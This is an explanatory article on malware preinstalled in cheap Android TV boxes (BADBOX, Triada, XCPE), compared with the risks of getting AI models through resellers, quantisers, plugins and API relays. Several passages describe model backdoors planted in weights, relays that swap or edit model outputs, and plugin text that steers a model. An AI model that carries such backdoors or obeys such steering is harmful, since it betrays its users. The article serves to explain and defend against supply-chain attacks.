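# Malware preinstalled on cheap Android TV boxes, and what it suggests about trusting AI models bought through resellers

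## How devices and AI models reach buyers through intermediaries

An Android TV box is a small computer that plugs into a television and streams video. It runs a version of Android, Google's operating system for phones and other devices. The cheapest boxes pass through many hands before reaching their users, as do many AI models. An intermediary is anyone who handles such a product between its maker and its user and could change it. Most of what intermediaries do is useful. But in 2023 security researchers reported that one cheap box, the T95, shipped with malware already in its system software, and people who get AI models from strangers and resellers may run a similar risk. How similar depends on who handles each product and what they can do to it.

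Android TV boxes from unfamiliar brands cost between $40 and $400, Krebs on Security (2026) reported, and independent merchants sell them on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart, often with the promise of free subscription channels. Some websites similarly sell access to AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest, for less than the developer charges. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten services that advertised GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 below the official price. Neither kind of buyer can see everyone who handled the product. Someone who buys a TV box can see the brand on the carton and the merchant's name on the receipt. Someone who buys model access through a reseller can see a model name in each reply, but the reseller controls that field and can put any name there.

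An intermediary can cheat these buyers in two broad ways. The first is contamination, which means adding something harmful to a product that still does its advertised job, such as a TV box that plays films but also runs malware. The second is substitution, which means delivering a different, usually cheaper, product under the name of the one the customer bought.

### The path of a TV box

The supply chain for a TV box starts with a chip maker, which sells the processor and its low-level software. Chip makers' own programs can end up in the finished device. For example, MediaTek developed a logging component that many Android phones carry, as Gamba, Rashed and colleagues noted in *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (2019).

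A contract manufacturer then designs a device around the chip and builds it. The company whose name goes on the carton may only send the manufacturer a specification, a target price and its branding, an arrangement called white labelling. *Comprehensive Traceability for Android Supply-Chain Security*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes how this works for phones and concludes that many Android brands have no idea what went into the product they sell.

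The hardware needs firmware, the system software that somebody installs before the sale. On an Android device, this includes the operating system and all the apps that come with it. Android's source code is open, so any manufacturer can build a custom version. In *A Deep Dive into Reversing Android Pre-Installed Apps*, Stone (2019) reported that a new device comes with 100 to 400 apps, and explained that firmware attracts criminals because they need to persuade only one company to include their app, instead of persuading thousands of users to install it. Firmware also sits in a part of the storage that the owner normally cannot change, so an ordinary owner often cannot delete an unwanted app that came with the system.

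Many manufacturers buy firmware from a separate supplier. Trend Micro explains that a supplier can quote a low price for the software and recover the lost profit by quietly bundling other companies' apps, for a fee of 1 to 10 yuan (about $0.14 to $1.37) per app per device. A supplier that put ten such apps on each box at 5 yuan apiece would earn 50 yuan, or about $7, a large sum on a product that retails for $40. The manufacturer benefits from the low firmware price, so it has little reason to question it.

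Even a manufacturer that writes its own firmware may hire an outside developer to add a feature that standard Android lacks, such as face unlock. The manufacturer sends the developer the complete system image, a single file containing all the system software, and the developer returns it with the feature added. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) describes this practice and recommends a security review of the returned image, since the developer could have changed any part of it.

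A repackager can then replace the firmware on an existing device with a new version, a technique Trend Micro calls reflashing. *Lemon Group's Cybercriminal Businesses Built on Preinfected Devices* (2023), also from Trend Micro, dates the spread of reflashing to around 2010, when hobbyists used it to get longer battery life or extra features from their phones. Traders can use the same technique to load other software onto finished boxes. According to Vasilyeva (2024) in *Trojans All the Way Down*, a report from the security company HUMAN, anyone can order a batch of off-brand boxes, add their own firmware and sell them through any reseller that will take them.

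The box finally reaches a marketplace seller, who may know nothing about it beyond the listing and the wholesale price. After the sale, whoever controls the box's update mechanism can still install more software whenever it is online, which is most of its working life. A warehouse inspection therefore covers only the software on the box that day.

### Four paths of a model

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of them. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and when a developer publishes one, anyone can run the model on their own hardware. Most published models are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing model files that hosted more than two million models by late 2025.

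In the shortest path, the user downloads the model from the developer's account on this hub, and the hub is the only intermediary. Besides the weights, the download includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes, and usually a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format the model saw in training. Changing either file can alter what the model does without changing any of the weights.

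People often download a copy of a model from someone other than its developer. One reason is that other people fine-tune models, training them further on a smaller set of examples to make them better at, say, medical questions or a particular style of writing. Another is that they quantise models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

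To quantise a model, a program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number that, multiplied by the scale, comes close to the original. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.13, −0.05 and 0.31 are stored as 3, −1 and 6, and read back as 0.15, −0.05 and 0.30 when the model runs. Two of the three weights have shifted slightly, which is normal and usually does little harm to the answers. The user is now running a file that the original developer never made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes this as the ordinary situation for people who run models on their own machines, with the developer vouching for the full-precision weights and a third party supplying the quantised file.

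Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) call these converters a new layer of intermediaries in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They found that three organisations that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the hub's models as family trees, in which some branches run through many generations of fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions. By mid-2026 the hub held 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quoted. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes an Unsloth build and uploads the result has put at least two intermediaries between the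 developer and the next user.

Plugins reach users by a different route and leave the model's weights unchanged. They are add-on code or instructions that give a model new abilities, such as searching a company's files or sending an email. Developers also publish them as "skills" (written instructions, sometimes with scripts) and as tool servers (programs that the model can call over a connection). Any code in a plugin runs with whatever access the user has granted, and the text it returns goes into the model's input, where it can steer what the model does next. A user with an unmodified model from a reputable developer can therefore still depend on an unknown plugin author for much of the model's behaviour.

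On the last path, buyers get access to a model through a relay, not a copy of the model. The strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run only on servers that these companies control or approve, and users reach them through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A relay is a service in the middle of that connection. The user's software sends it a model name, the conversation and any instructions. The relay's operator chooses where to forward them, and the relay returns an answer and a count of the text processed, which determines the bill. Wu and colleagues explain that people use relays because they cost less, accept more convenient payment methods or serve regions where the official service is unavailable.

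A relay can read the conversation despite encryption, because the user's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a separate one to the next server. The relay can also rewrite the request, send it to another model or edit the answer. Some changes are part of the service, such as translating between different providers' formats or switching to a backup model if the customer has agreed to that. A relay may also buy its access from another relay, in which case the customer can't tell from a faulty answer which relay caused the fault.

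### Digests and signatures

Someone who downloads a model file can at least examine it. The basic tool for this is the digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The digest of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h changes a single bit of the file, and the digest then begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a file of many gigabytes also produces a different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, so two files with matching digests can be treated as identical.

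A digest is useful only to someone who knows the correct value. If the same website supplies both the file and the digest, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A signature deals with this problem by using a pair of mathematically linked keys, one that the publisher keeps secret and one that it makes public. The publisher computes the file's digest and uses the secret key to produce a signature from it. The user computes the digest of the downloaded copy and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if the file has changed, and only someone with the secret key can make a new signature that passes.

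A valid signature shows the user that the holder of a certain key approved a certain file, but it doesn't establish who that holder is. Android apps are also signed, and they carry a certificate that names the key's owner, but the owners write these certificates themselves. Gamba and colleagues collected about 1,200 of these certificates from apps preinstalled on phones and other devices, and 115 of them gave only "Android" as the name.

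A mismatched digest also does not prove that anyone has tampered with the file, because honest copies of the same model from different publishers usually have different digests. *EvoCache* (2026) examined 738 cases in which different publishers on Hugging Face offered the same model at the same quantisation setting. In 724 of them, the publishers shared no identical files. Publishers can choose different scales for different parts of the model, or different sample text to decide which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai show that even the settings used to build the conversion program can change the resulting bytes.

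### Integrity, identity and harmlessness

Buyers who ask whether they can trust a product tend to treat three questions as one: whether it is exactly what a particular party released (integrity), whether it is the product named on its label (identity), and whether it will do anything that hurts the user or others (harmlessness). Digests and signatures can be used to check integrity directly and sometimes help confirm identity, but they don't directly test whether a product is harmless.

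Almost any combination of answers is possible. If a relay sends every request to the real Claude Opus 5 but edits the replies, identity holds and integrity fails. A converter who plants a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that the planter can later activate, can sign the altered file, and, as Liu and Tsai point out, the signature is just as valid as an honest one. Integrity then holds, because the user receives exactly what the converter released, but identity fails, because the file is labelled as a faithful copy of the developer's model and isn't one. A reseller who swaps an expensive model for a cheap one may deliver something harmless that is not what the customer paid for.

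The hardest case for a buyer is a harmful product that passes checks of both integrity and identity. Suppose a developer plants harmful behaviour in a model's original weights and publishes them under the developer's own name. An honest converter quantises the model, signs the file and uploads it with an accurate label. A careful user downloads the file, confirms that the signature is valid, repeats the conversion from the original weights with the same settings, and gets the same digest. The file is accurately labelled and nobody has tampered with it, but it still carries the harmful behaviour the developer planted. Liu and Tsai say their method of checking conversions cannot detect this case, since an honest conversion of a malicious model reproduces perfectly. Finding the problem would take evidence about how the model behaves or how its developer trained it.

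## The infected Android TV boxes found in 2023

Daniel Milisic, a security researcher, bought a T95 on Amazon to use as a small computer for running Pi-hole, a program that blocks ads and trackers. Paganini (2023), in *T95 Android TV Box sold on Amazon hides sophisticated malware*, found the same model on Amazon and AliExpress for as little as $40. Pi-hole handles DNS lookups, the requests a device sends to find the numerical address behind a website's name. It blocks an ad by not looking up the server the ad comes from, and it logs every request. When Milisic routed the T95's lookups through Pi-hole, he saw the box trying to reach many addresses already known as active malware servers.

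He published his findings in January 2023 in *AllWinner H616/H618 & RockChip 3328 Android Malware Analysis · Cleanup*, under the account name DesktopECHO. The T95's firmware was signed with Android's test keys, which are meant for devices still in development. These keys come with Android's public source code, so anyone can sign firmware with them, and the signature didn't show who had made or changed the software. The box also accepted connections from Android's debugging tool over Wi-Fi and cable as soon as it was switched on. Programmers use this tool to control a device and install apps on it from another computer, so anyone on the same home network could have done this to the T95.

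Milisic removed several layers of malware but couldn't get rid of the last one, which attached itself to a central Android process. None of the antivirus products he tried detected it. The best he could do was have Pi-hole answer the malware's DNS lookups with a false address. He also had to redirect other traffic, because the malware switched to outside DNS servers when it got no useful answer.

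Shutting down the command servers, from which the boxes fetched their instructions, took months. Milisic reported them in January to Linode, which hosted them, and got a reply he considered nonsensical. In March the operators pointed one server's name at an unusable address. This stopped boxes from downloading from it, but the operators could reverse the change at any time. Linode shut down the remaining three servers in April, after Milisic complained on Reddit.

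In May, Budington (2023) reported in *Android TV Boxes Sold on Amazon Come Pre-Loaded with Malware* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, had independently confirmed the findings. By then the list of affected boxes had grown to four: the T95, T95Max, X12-Plus and X88-Pro-10. EFF named AllWinner and RockChip as the manufacturers, but Milisic listed them as the makers of the processors, which many brands can buy. AllWinner denied that any malware was present and attributed the traffic to Logcat, Android's ordinary logging tool. EFF replied that Logcat was not involved.

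The cybersecurity company HUMAN Security had found the same operation through suspicious ad traffic. In mid-2022 its researchers examined an Android app that sent such traffic and misreported the device it was running on. That app and several related ones contacted a server that Milisic later saw in his own T95's traffic. HUMAN bought a T95 and other cheap devices, and published its results in October 2023 with the press release *HUMAN Disrupts Digital Supply Chain Threat Actor Scheme Originating from China* (2023). The company named the network of infected devices BADBOX and the related ad fraud PEACHPIT.

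These investigators gave the malware different names. Milisic thought it resembled CopyCat, older Android malware. Budington assigned it to the BianLian family, a variant of which EFF had studied the year before. HUMAN described it as based on Triada, which researchers first found in 2016. The different names are weak evidence of separate infections, because all three were writing about the T95 and HUMAN confirmed Milisic's findings on its own unit. Researchers sort malware into families by similarities in code and behaviour, and malware on a box that keeps downloading new code can resemble more than one family. Milisic's T95 also contained a second malicious program that he considered unrelated to the first.

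### From first boot to ad fraud

According to HUMAN's technical report, by Vasilyeva, the infection begins in a system library, a file of shared code that almost every program on an Android device loads when it starts. Somebody had added encrypted functions to this library. The malware therefore ran without the owner installing or opening anything, and it could get inside every app on the device, including the one for text messages.

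When the T95 started up, the altered library decrypted a second piece of code and loaded it into memory. This code immediately contacted a command server, which sent back a compressed archive with two encrypted files. One was a program with an image file's name. The other listed the launchers, the apps that draw the home screen, for various device models, which HUMAN took to be the models the malware could run on. The malware then inserted the downloaded program into the T95's own launcher. If anyone deleted this program from memory, it came back at once.

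From then on the box took its instructions from a second command server, which coordinated the fraud and occasionally updated the malware. The firmware needed only enough code to make the first contact, and the operators could decide long after the sale what each box would do. They could also develop new kinds of fraud and send the code to boxes people had owned for years.

The ad-fraud module fetched the program that requested the ads only after a set of delays. One of the module's tasks ran after five seconds and then every ten minutes, but another waited ten hours. Vasilyeva explains that the delays made the fraud harder to catch by watching a running device. A tester who plugged in a T95 for an afternoon might have seen no fake ad traffic. But the box first contacted a command server within moments of starting up, so a log of its network lookups, like the one Milisic kept, would have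 shown that contact.

A factory reset doesn't remove the malware from a BADBOX device. The reset erases the owner's apps, accounts and settings, but leaves the preinstalled system software, which contains the malware. When the box restarts, it contacts the command server again.

Installing clean firmware would solve the problem, but EFF found that buyers had no clean version to install, and Milisic had searched for one without success. He wrote a script that stopped the malware from saving its downloads, but the original code in the firmware still ran, and few owners would be able to use the script. HUMAN advised people to stop using the devices.

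### What HUMAN counted

HUMAN saw signs of BADBOX on more than 74,000 Android phones, tablets and TV boxes in 227 countries and territories, including some on the networks of American public schools. It said it could not estimate the total number of infected devices. Its count included only devices that had contacted the command servers and begun to send fraudulent traffic, so it missed infected boxes that sat unused or that the operators had not yet activated.

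The same detection data included at least 200 types of device. Burgess, in *Thousands of Android devices come with unkillable backdoor preinstalled*, reported that HUMAN had confirmed the backdoor on only eight models, seven TV boxes and one tablet. For the other types, the evidence was network traffic that looked like an infected device's, which is good but not as strong as finding the altered library.

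Gavin Reid, HUMAN's head of information security, said that 80 percent of the devices the company had bought from online retailers carried BADBOX. HUMAN did not say how many devices it bought or how it chose them. If the eight confirmed models made up that entire 80 percent, HUMAN would have tested ten models. It also started by buying a model that Milisic had already shown to be infected, and may well have gone on to buy similar ones. The figure shows that a buyer could easily come across an infected box in 2023, but not that four in five cheap boxes on the market had malware.

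The PEACHPIT figures cover a different group of devices. At its peak, the fraud ran on 121,000 Android devices and 159,000 iPhones and iPads, which together made an average of 4 billion ad requests a day. That is about 14,000 requests per device each day, or ten a minute.

More than half of these devices were Apple's, and HUMAN found no BADBOX backdoor on any of them. They were part of the fraud because their owners had installed ordinary-looking apps, such as ones for abdominal exercises or tracking water intake. The fraud used 39 such apps for Android, iOS and TV devices, which were installed more than 15 million times in total. The 4 billion requests therefore cover the whole fraud, and nobody has published the share that came from infected boxes.

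The people selling access to BADBOX devices claimed much larger numbers, advertising more than 10 million home internet addresses and 7 million mobile ones, according to Burgess. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and one home can go through several addresses in a year as its internet provider reassigns them. Trend Micro was following a second group that also used infected Android devices. That group's public-facing company claimed more than 20 million devices, with up to 2 million online at a time. Trend Micro researcher Fyodor Yarochkin told Burgess that his company's network data made those figures believable.

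### How a box earns money

Advertisers pay when somebody sees or clicks on an ad. An infected box opened web pages in a hidden browser window, loaded the ads on them and clicked on some. It also sent false information so that the requests seemed to come from other apps and other models of phone, tablet or TV. Vasilyeva observed ads loading successfully while the screen was off. Advertisers paid for views and clicks that no person had made, and part of the money went to the people behind the fake traffic. Reid, working from incomplete data, told Burgess that they could easily have made $2 million in one month.

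The operators also sold access to people's home internet connections. A residential proxy service lets a customer send web traffic through somebody else's home, so the traffic appears to come from the household's IP address instead of the customer's. Some customers use these services to copy large numbers of web pages, and others use them to break into accounts or hide the source of an attack. The malware connected the box to both the customer's side and the website, and the box passed data between them. If the customer committed a crime this way, the activity could be traced to the box's owner.

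The operators' third business was fake accounts, although HUMAN was less sure of its purpose. The malware could read text messages before the user did, including the one-time codes that WhatsApp sends to confirm a new account. It could also create Gmail accounts, which looked genuine to Google because they came from an ordinary device on a home connection. Vasilyeva suggested that the operators might use such accounts for invented app developers, among other purposes.

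The best figures for what a single box can earn come from a later, apparently separate operation. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) described how Pedro Falé, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, registered an expired web address that H96 streaming sticks, a popular brand, were still contacting. About 38,000 devices connected to the address, nearly all disguised as mobile phones. They were clicking on ads on websites full of machine-written articles, and those websites showed ads only to visitors that matched this disguise.

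Bitsight estimated the revenue at close to $50,000 a day. That is about $1.30 per device per day, or $480 a year, from a product that may have sold for a tenth of that. Falé considered the estimate conservative because it left out income from proxy services and covered only one of the operation's older addresses.

An H96 stick usually worked as a proxy when it detected a signal from the television, and waited for ad-fraud work when the television was off. Falé believed the operators did this because ad fraud uses more computing power and could have made films stutter. The T95 also had to work properly as a streaming box, or few people would have kept it plugged in. Operators of this kind of malware profit from keeping customers satisfied, which is one reason good reviews are poor evidence that a box is clean.

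### Where the malware entered

HUMAN could not establish who had infected the boxes. Vasilyeva says it happened "at some point" between their manufacture and their delivery to resellers, shops and warehouses. The firmware supplier, an outside developer who worked on the system image, or anyone who reflashed the finished boxes could have done it. In its press release, HUMAN blamed "repackaging factories in China". It also gave police information about the facilities that had made some of the devices, so it may have known more than it published. The same backdoor was found on some 200 types of device under many brand names, which suggests that an intermediary who handled software or hardware for many brands planted it.

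At least one manufacturer also appears to have been willing to sell access to its customers' devices. When a HUMAN researcher posing as an app developer wrote to a company that made BADBOX-infected products, the company said it could install any app remotely, even without the user's consent. This makes it harder to see every manufacturer as a victim of its suppliers, though it doesn't prove that the company planted the backdoor.

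Investigators could be more specific about Triada, an older infection. It started in 2016 as malicious apps that used security flaws in Android to take over a phone. Google improved its defences, and in the summer of 2017 it saw a new version that came preinstalled. That July, the security company Dr. Web reported Triada in the firmware of several budget phones, including the Leagoo M8 and the Nomu S20, as Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Built into Android Firmware* recounts.

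The new version of Triada hid in the function that apps use to write messages to the system log. Apps do this many times per second, so the malicious code ran almost constantly, each time with the permissions of the app that wrote the message. By running inside the Google Play app, Triada could install other apps that seemed to come from Google's store.

Google concluded that Triada got into phones through an outside developer that phone makers had hired to add features to their system images, and believed this developer used the names Yehuo and Blazefire. Krebs on Security (2019) put the number of affected devices in the millions and traced both names to a Chinese company with a long history in mobile malware. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the phone makers knew about the malware.

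Because the phone makers were known companies that cooperated with Google, they could send out updates that removed Triada from phones already in use. T95 owners had nobody to provide such an update. In the worst case, the people who controlled the box's updates had infected it themselves.

BADBOX's resemblance to Triada doesn't mean it entered by the same route, and later cases point to different intermediaries. In 2024 Dr. Web found malware called Vo1d on 1.3 million TV boxes but could not work out how it got there, according to Slashdot. In February 2026 the security company Kaspersky reported a backdoor called Keenadu on more than 13,700 Android tablets. CyberInsider reported that the attackers had inserted it during the firmware build, and InCyber quoted Kaspersky's view that the suppliers may not have known.

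These operations also overlap. The Hacker News (2026) reported that BADBOX had delivered Keenadu to some devices, and that the server infrastructure of BADBOX and Triada was connected. By contrast, in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), Google concluded with high confidence that the manufacturer Videostrong had developed and planted the XCPE backdoor itself. So a buyer can't tell who put malware in a box's firmware just from knowing it is there.

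### BADBOX 2.0, Superbox and Kimwolf

The 2023 discoveries did some damage to the business. HUMAN's countermeasures cut PEACHPIT's traffic to less than 1% of its peak, and the operators took the remaining BADBOX command servers offline. But the infected firmware stayed on the boxes, and boxes already working as proxies kept doing so. Reid compared the boxes to sleeper cells waiting for instructions.

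After the authorities and security companies disrupted the original BADBOX again in 2024, researchers found a successor, BADBOX 2.0. In March 2025 HUMAN reported that it had infected at least a million devices, which now included projectors and car entertainment systems as well as TV boxes and tablets. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Google sued 25 unidentified people that July, accusing them of running the operation, and put the number of infected devices at more than ten million. HUMAN's figure was a minimum, so the tenfold difference doesn't show that the operation grew.

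In June 2025, the FBI issued a public warning, "Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity", which EFF linked to this new generation of BADBOX. According to the warning, criminals could get into a home network either by putting malware on a product before it was sold, as with the T95, or by putting a backdoor in an app that the owner had to download during setup.

Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, a streaming device sold at Best Buy and Walmart for about $400. To get the thousands of free channels that draw people to the product, the owner has to replace Google's app store with an unofficial one and install streaming apps from there. These apps also add the owner's internet connection to a residential proxy network.

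Censys, a company that indexes devices connected to the internet, studied several of these boxes and found that they immediately contacted a proxy service called Grass. The founder of Grass denied any affiliation with the maker of the boxes and said people seemed to be using the boxes' proxy network to take advantage of Grass. Superbox says on its website that it sells only hardware and that customers choose their own apps, but customers who decline the apps don't get the free channels. A Superbox costs ten times as much as the cheapest T95, but the higher price didn't protect buyers.

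By 2026 investigators had traced some of this traffic to established businesses. In June Krebs on Security (2026) reported that several security firms had linked Popa, a network of millions of TV boxes, to NetNut, a proxy service run by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. In July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of web domains associated with NetNut, and Google disabled the accounts NetNut had used to control devices. Google had already acted against another large proxy network, IPIDEA, in January.

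These proxy networks also helped a third party take over the boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet (a group of infected devices under one party's control), spread rapidly from October 2025. Its operators used it to flood websites and networks with so much traffic that they stopped responding. According to Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026), the security company Synthient counted more than 2 million infected devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security.

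A home router normally blocks outsiders from contacting the devices behind it, but a box that works as a proxy is already inside the home and passes on requests from paying strangers. Many proxy services failed to stop their customers from sending requests to other devices on the same home network. Kimwolf's operators used this gap to look for devices that accepted commands without a password, which they could then infect with a single command. The open debugging port that Milisic had found on his T95 is this sort of weakness, so a box could be dangerous to its owner even if its firmware contained no malware.

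Synthient advised owners to wipe or destroy infected boxes. SecurityWeek reported that Synthient also warned 11 proxy providers in December 2025 and that IPIDEA closed its security gap later that month. Some boxes already had Kimwolf's software on them when they came from the seller, so attackers didn't need such a gap to infect them.

The operators seem to have had another way in. In January 2026 a former associate of theirs gave Krebs on Security a screenshot that showed them logged in to the control panel of BADBOX 2.0. With that access they could use a backdoor planted by other criminals to load Kimwolf directly onto infected boxes, even if the proxy services had fixed their systems. Krebs was sceptical at first, but found that email addresses in the screenshot led to web domains that HUMAN had already tied to BADBOX 2.0.

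In 2026 the US Justice Department, with help from Canada and Germany, disrupted the command servers of Kimwolf and several related botnets, according to Briefly's *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS*. By November dozens of proxy providers had repaired their networks in response to Synthient's research. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reported that these repairs had helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, and that network operators could handle attacks from these far more easily.

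## What certification and marketplaces failed to catch

Most buyers can't examine a TV box's firmware, so they rely on others to check it. Google tests Android devices before it lets them carry its apps, and marketplaces decide which boxes to list. By late 2026, infected boxes had passed Google's tests and been listed on marketplaces.

Google labels Android devices that pass its tests "Play Protect certified". A manufacturer needs this certification to preinstall the Play Store and Google's other apps. But a manufacturer that doesn't need those apps can use Android's open source code to build and sell a box without Google ever testing it.

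### What certification and verified boot check

The compatibility tests check that Android works on the device as app developers expect, for example that an app can't use the microphone unless the owner has agreed. The manufacturer runs these automated tests and sends Google the results. Security tests look for known flaws that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. Since 2018 Google has also scanned manufacturers' system images for harmful apps. According to its security report for that year, the scan stopped 242 infected images from reaching buyers. Certification therefore catches some malware, but it covers only the software the manufacturer submitted.

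Verified boot is a separate protection on the device itself, which checks at every start that the software carries the expected signature. The processor uses a public key that nobody can easily replace to check the first program that runs. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. The system files are too large to check in full at every start, so Android divides them into small blocks, computes a digest of each, and combines the digests in layers until a single one remains, which the manufacturer signs. The device can then check each block as it reads it and reject any that has changed.

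If a trader reflashes such a box on its way to the shop, the check should fail, because the trader doesn't have the manufacturer's secret key. But verified boot can't protect buyers from the manufacturer, which has the key, or from a supplier whose code the manufacturer signs without a proper review. The phone makers that unknowingly shipped Triada would have signed the infected image themselves. Verified boot also doesn't check the storage for apps that the owner installs later, because the contents of that storage keep changing.

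### The advice to buy a certified box

When HUMAN published its BADBOX findings in 2023, Google told reporters that the infected devices were not certified and it therefore had no record of their test results. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) made the same point about the "uncertified devices" in BADBOX 2.0. Buyers could easily conclude that a certified box was safe. Experts quoted in TechSpot's *Cybercriminals target smart homes as BadBox 2.0 botnet spreads globally* listed choosing certified devices first among ways to reduce the risk.

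The advice was reasonable, because an uncertified box may have had no independent check. CE Pro's *Android TV Devices Again Subject of Large Botnet Operation* also described the devices in BADBOX 2.0 as mostly cheap and uncertified. But finding malware on uncertified boxes doesn't show that certified ones are clean.

On November 2, 2026, Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google blamed Videostrong. Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* describes the company as a certified Android TV partner. Videostrong sold criminals access to the boxes and loaded the criminals' software onto them. The criminals used the boxes to commit ad fraud, run residential proxies and install more malware, much as the operators of BADBOX had.

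Many of the boxes carried the brand MECOOL. *A major Android TV box maker just got busted by Google* (Simons, 2026) reports that the brand was on sale at Amazon and AliExpress, and treats Videostrong as the company behind it. Krebs on Security instead names the seller as Skyworth Technology, a publicly traded Chinese company, and reports that its boxes came with Videostrong's malware. If that is right, a buyer who looked into the company selling MECOOL boxes would have investigated Skyworth rather than Videostrong, the source of the malware.

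### How XCPE got through

XCPE's firmware contained an app called x.cpe, which ran with operating-system privileges. The Korean news report *구글, 인증 통과한 안드로이드 TV 박스 130만 대 봇넷 해체…제조사가 백도어 심었다* (송, 2026) cites Ars Technica's finding that the app did nothing malicious by itself but could install software that did. It also posed as a standard remote-management program, according to The Register's account in Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). Manufacturers use such programs for legitimate purposes such as sending updates. A tester who examined the system image could have found x.cpe and seen a powerful but plausible tool, with none of the fraud software.

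The fraud software arrived after the buyer switched on the box and connected it to the internet. The app contacted a command server, which gave it the login details for a second server that passed on the operators' instructions. The operators could then install apps, run commands and take screenshots. Certified devices have a malware scanner called Play Protect, but x.cpe turned it off by changing the setting that makes Android check new apps, according to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026).

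If an owner had found x.cpe and uninstalled it, the app would have returned at the next restart. Muncaster (2026), in *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, reports that the box reinstalled it from the /oem/ partition, a part of the storage that manufacturers use for their own additions. Verified boot would not have flagged a copy that the manufacturer had put there and signed.

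From August 2026 the operators also installed programs disguised as parts of Android. According to Zorz, these used a security flaw to write themselves into the system partition, which made them harder to remove. Verified boot is supposed to catch such changes, so at least some of the boxes probably didn't enforce it.

Google said that Videostrong used "obfuscation techniques" to exploit a gap in Google's tests, and that the malicious code loaded only after the first boot. The T95 had already fetched its malware at startup in 2023, and CGU (2025) listed a download on first boot among the three ways BADBOX 2.0 got onto devices. TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026) dates the first version of XCPE to 2024, so Google could have known about the technique before Videostrong used it.

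Testers still have difficulty catching malware that a box downloads after it is switched on. Clean boxes also contact a server and download updates when they first start, so a tester has to work out what each download does. The server's operator can also send nothing to a new box for a month, or withhold malware from any box that seems to be in a laboratory. A longer test would catch more malware, but a manufacturer that controls the server can always wait until the test is over.

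### The evidence against Videostrong

The case against Videostrong began when Synthient, which had earlier tracked Kimwolf, bought a MECOOL KM9PRO Max TV box in late 2025 and found the backdoor already installed. According to 송, the investigators then found a malware server whose files anyone could browse. It held the backdoor next to a document in the name of Videostrong's head of research and development. A Videostrong web address pointed to the same machine as one of the command servers, and the backdoor's signature contained several of the company's internal email addresses.

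Any one of these clues could be misleading, and the email addresses are the weakest because key owners write their own certificates. But anyone framing Videostrong would also have needed control of its web address. Google said it did not believe a rogue employee or an oversight was responsible, because it had found the malware in many models and brands over several years.

Videostrong had not answered questions from The Record or The Register by the time they published, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026). Simons also asked MECOOL for comment and reported no reply. Google's account is well supported, but the accused company's side is missing.

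Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the infected models were certified. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, describes all 1.3 million boxes as certified, but 송 writes only that a considerable number of the affected devices were, and *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* reports only that they included certified models. Synthient listed 182 model names but warned that a name alone can't confirm an infection. The list also includes white-label boxes, whose certification status may be hard to establish. It is safest to conclude that XCPE infected some certified models and possibly many.

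Even so, certification may reduce a buyer's risk. Google said in 2024 that more than 270 million Android TV devices were active each month. If every XCPE box had been certified, they would have made up about 0.5% of that number. The total includes televisions from large brands, so the share among cheap certified boxes must be higher. Other infections may also remain undiscovered, and there is no reliable total of uncertified boxes for comparison.

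### What Google changed

Certification also gave Google a company it could punish. The people it had sued over BADBOX 2.0 were unidentified, but Videostrong was a known company with a licence that Google could revoke. Google banned it, along with any future subsidiaries and affiliates, from making certified devices or supplying software to companies that do. Google also took down the domains that controlled the boxes, tightened its checks on the firmware of certified TV devices, and changed its review process to close the gap Videostrong had used.

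These measures did less for people who already owned a box. Arntz writes that the takedown cut the boxes off from their servers but left the backdoor in the firmware, where other criminals might be able to use it. By November 8, Google had not published instructions for removing the backdoor or said whether the affected models would lose their certification. Song reports that Videostrong's website was still advertising "Google certified" boxes on the day Google announced the ban.

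A valid signature from a dishonest maker proves, at most, who the maker is. The signature on XCPE later helped investigators trace it to Videostrong, but it could not have warned people buying the box. A signature on a model file has the same limit.

### Reviews, tests and removals

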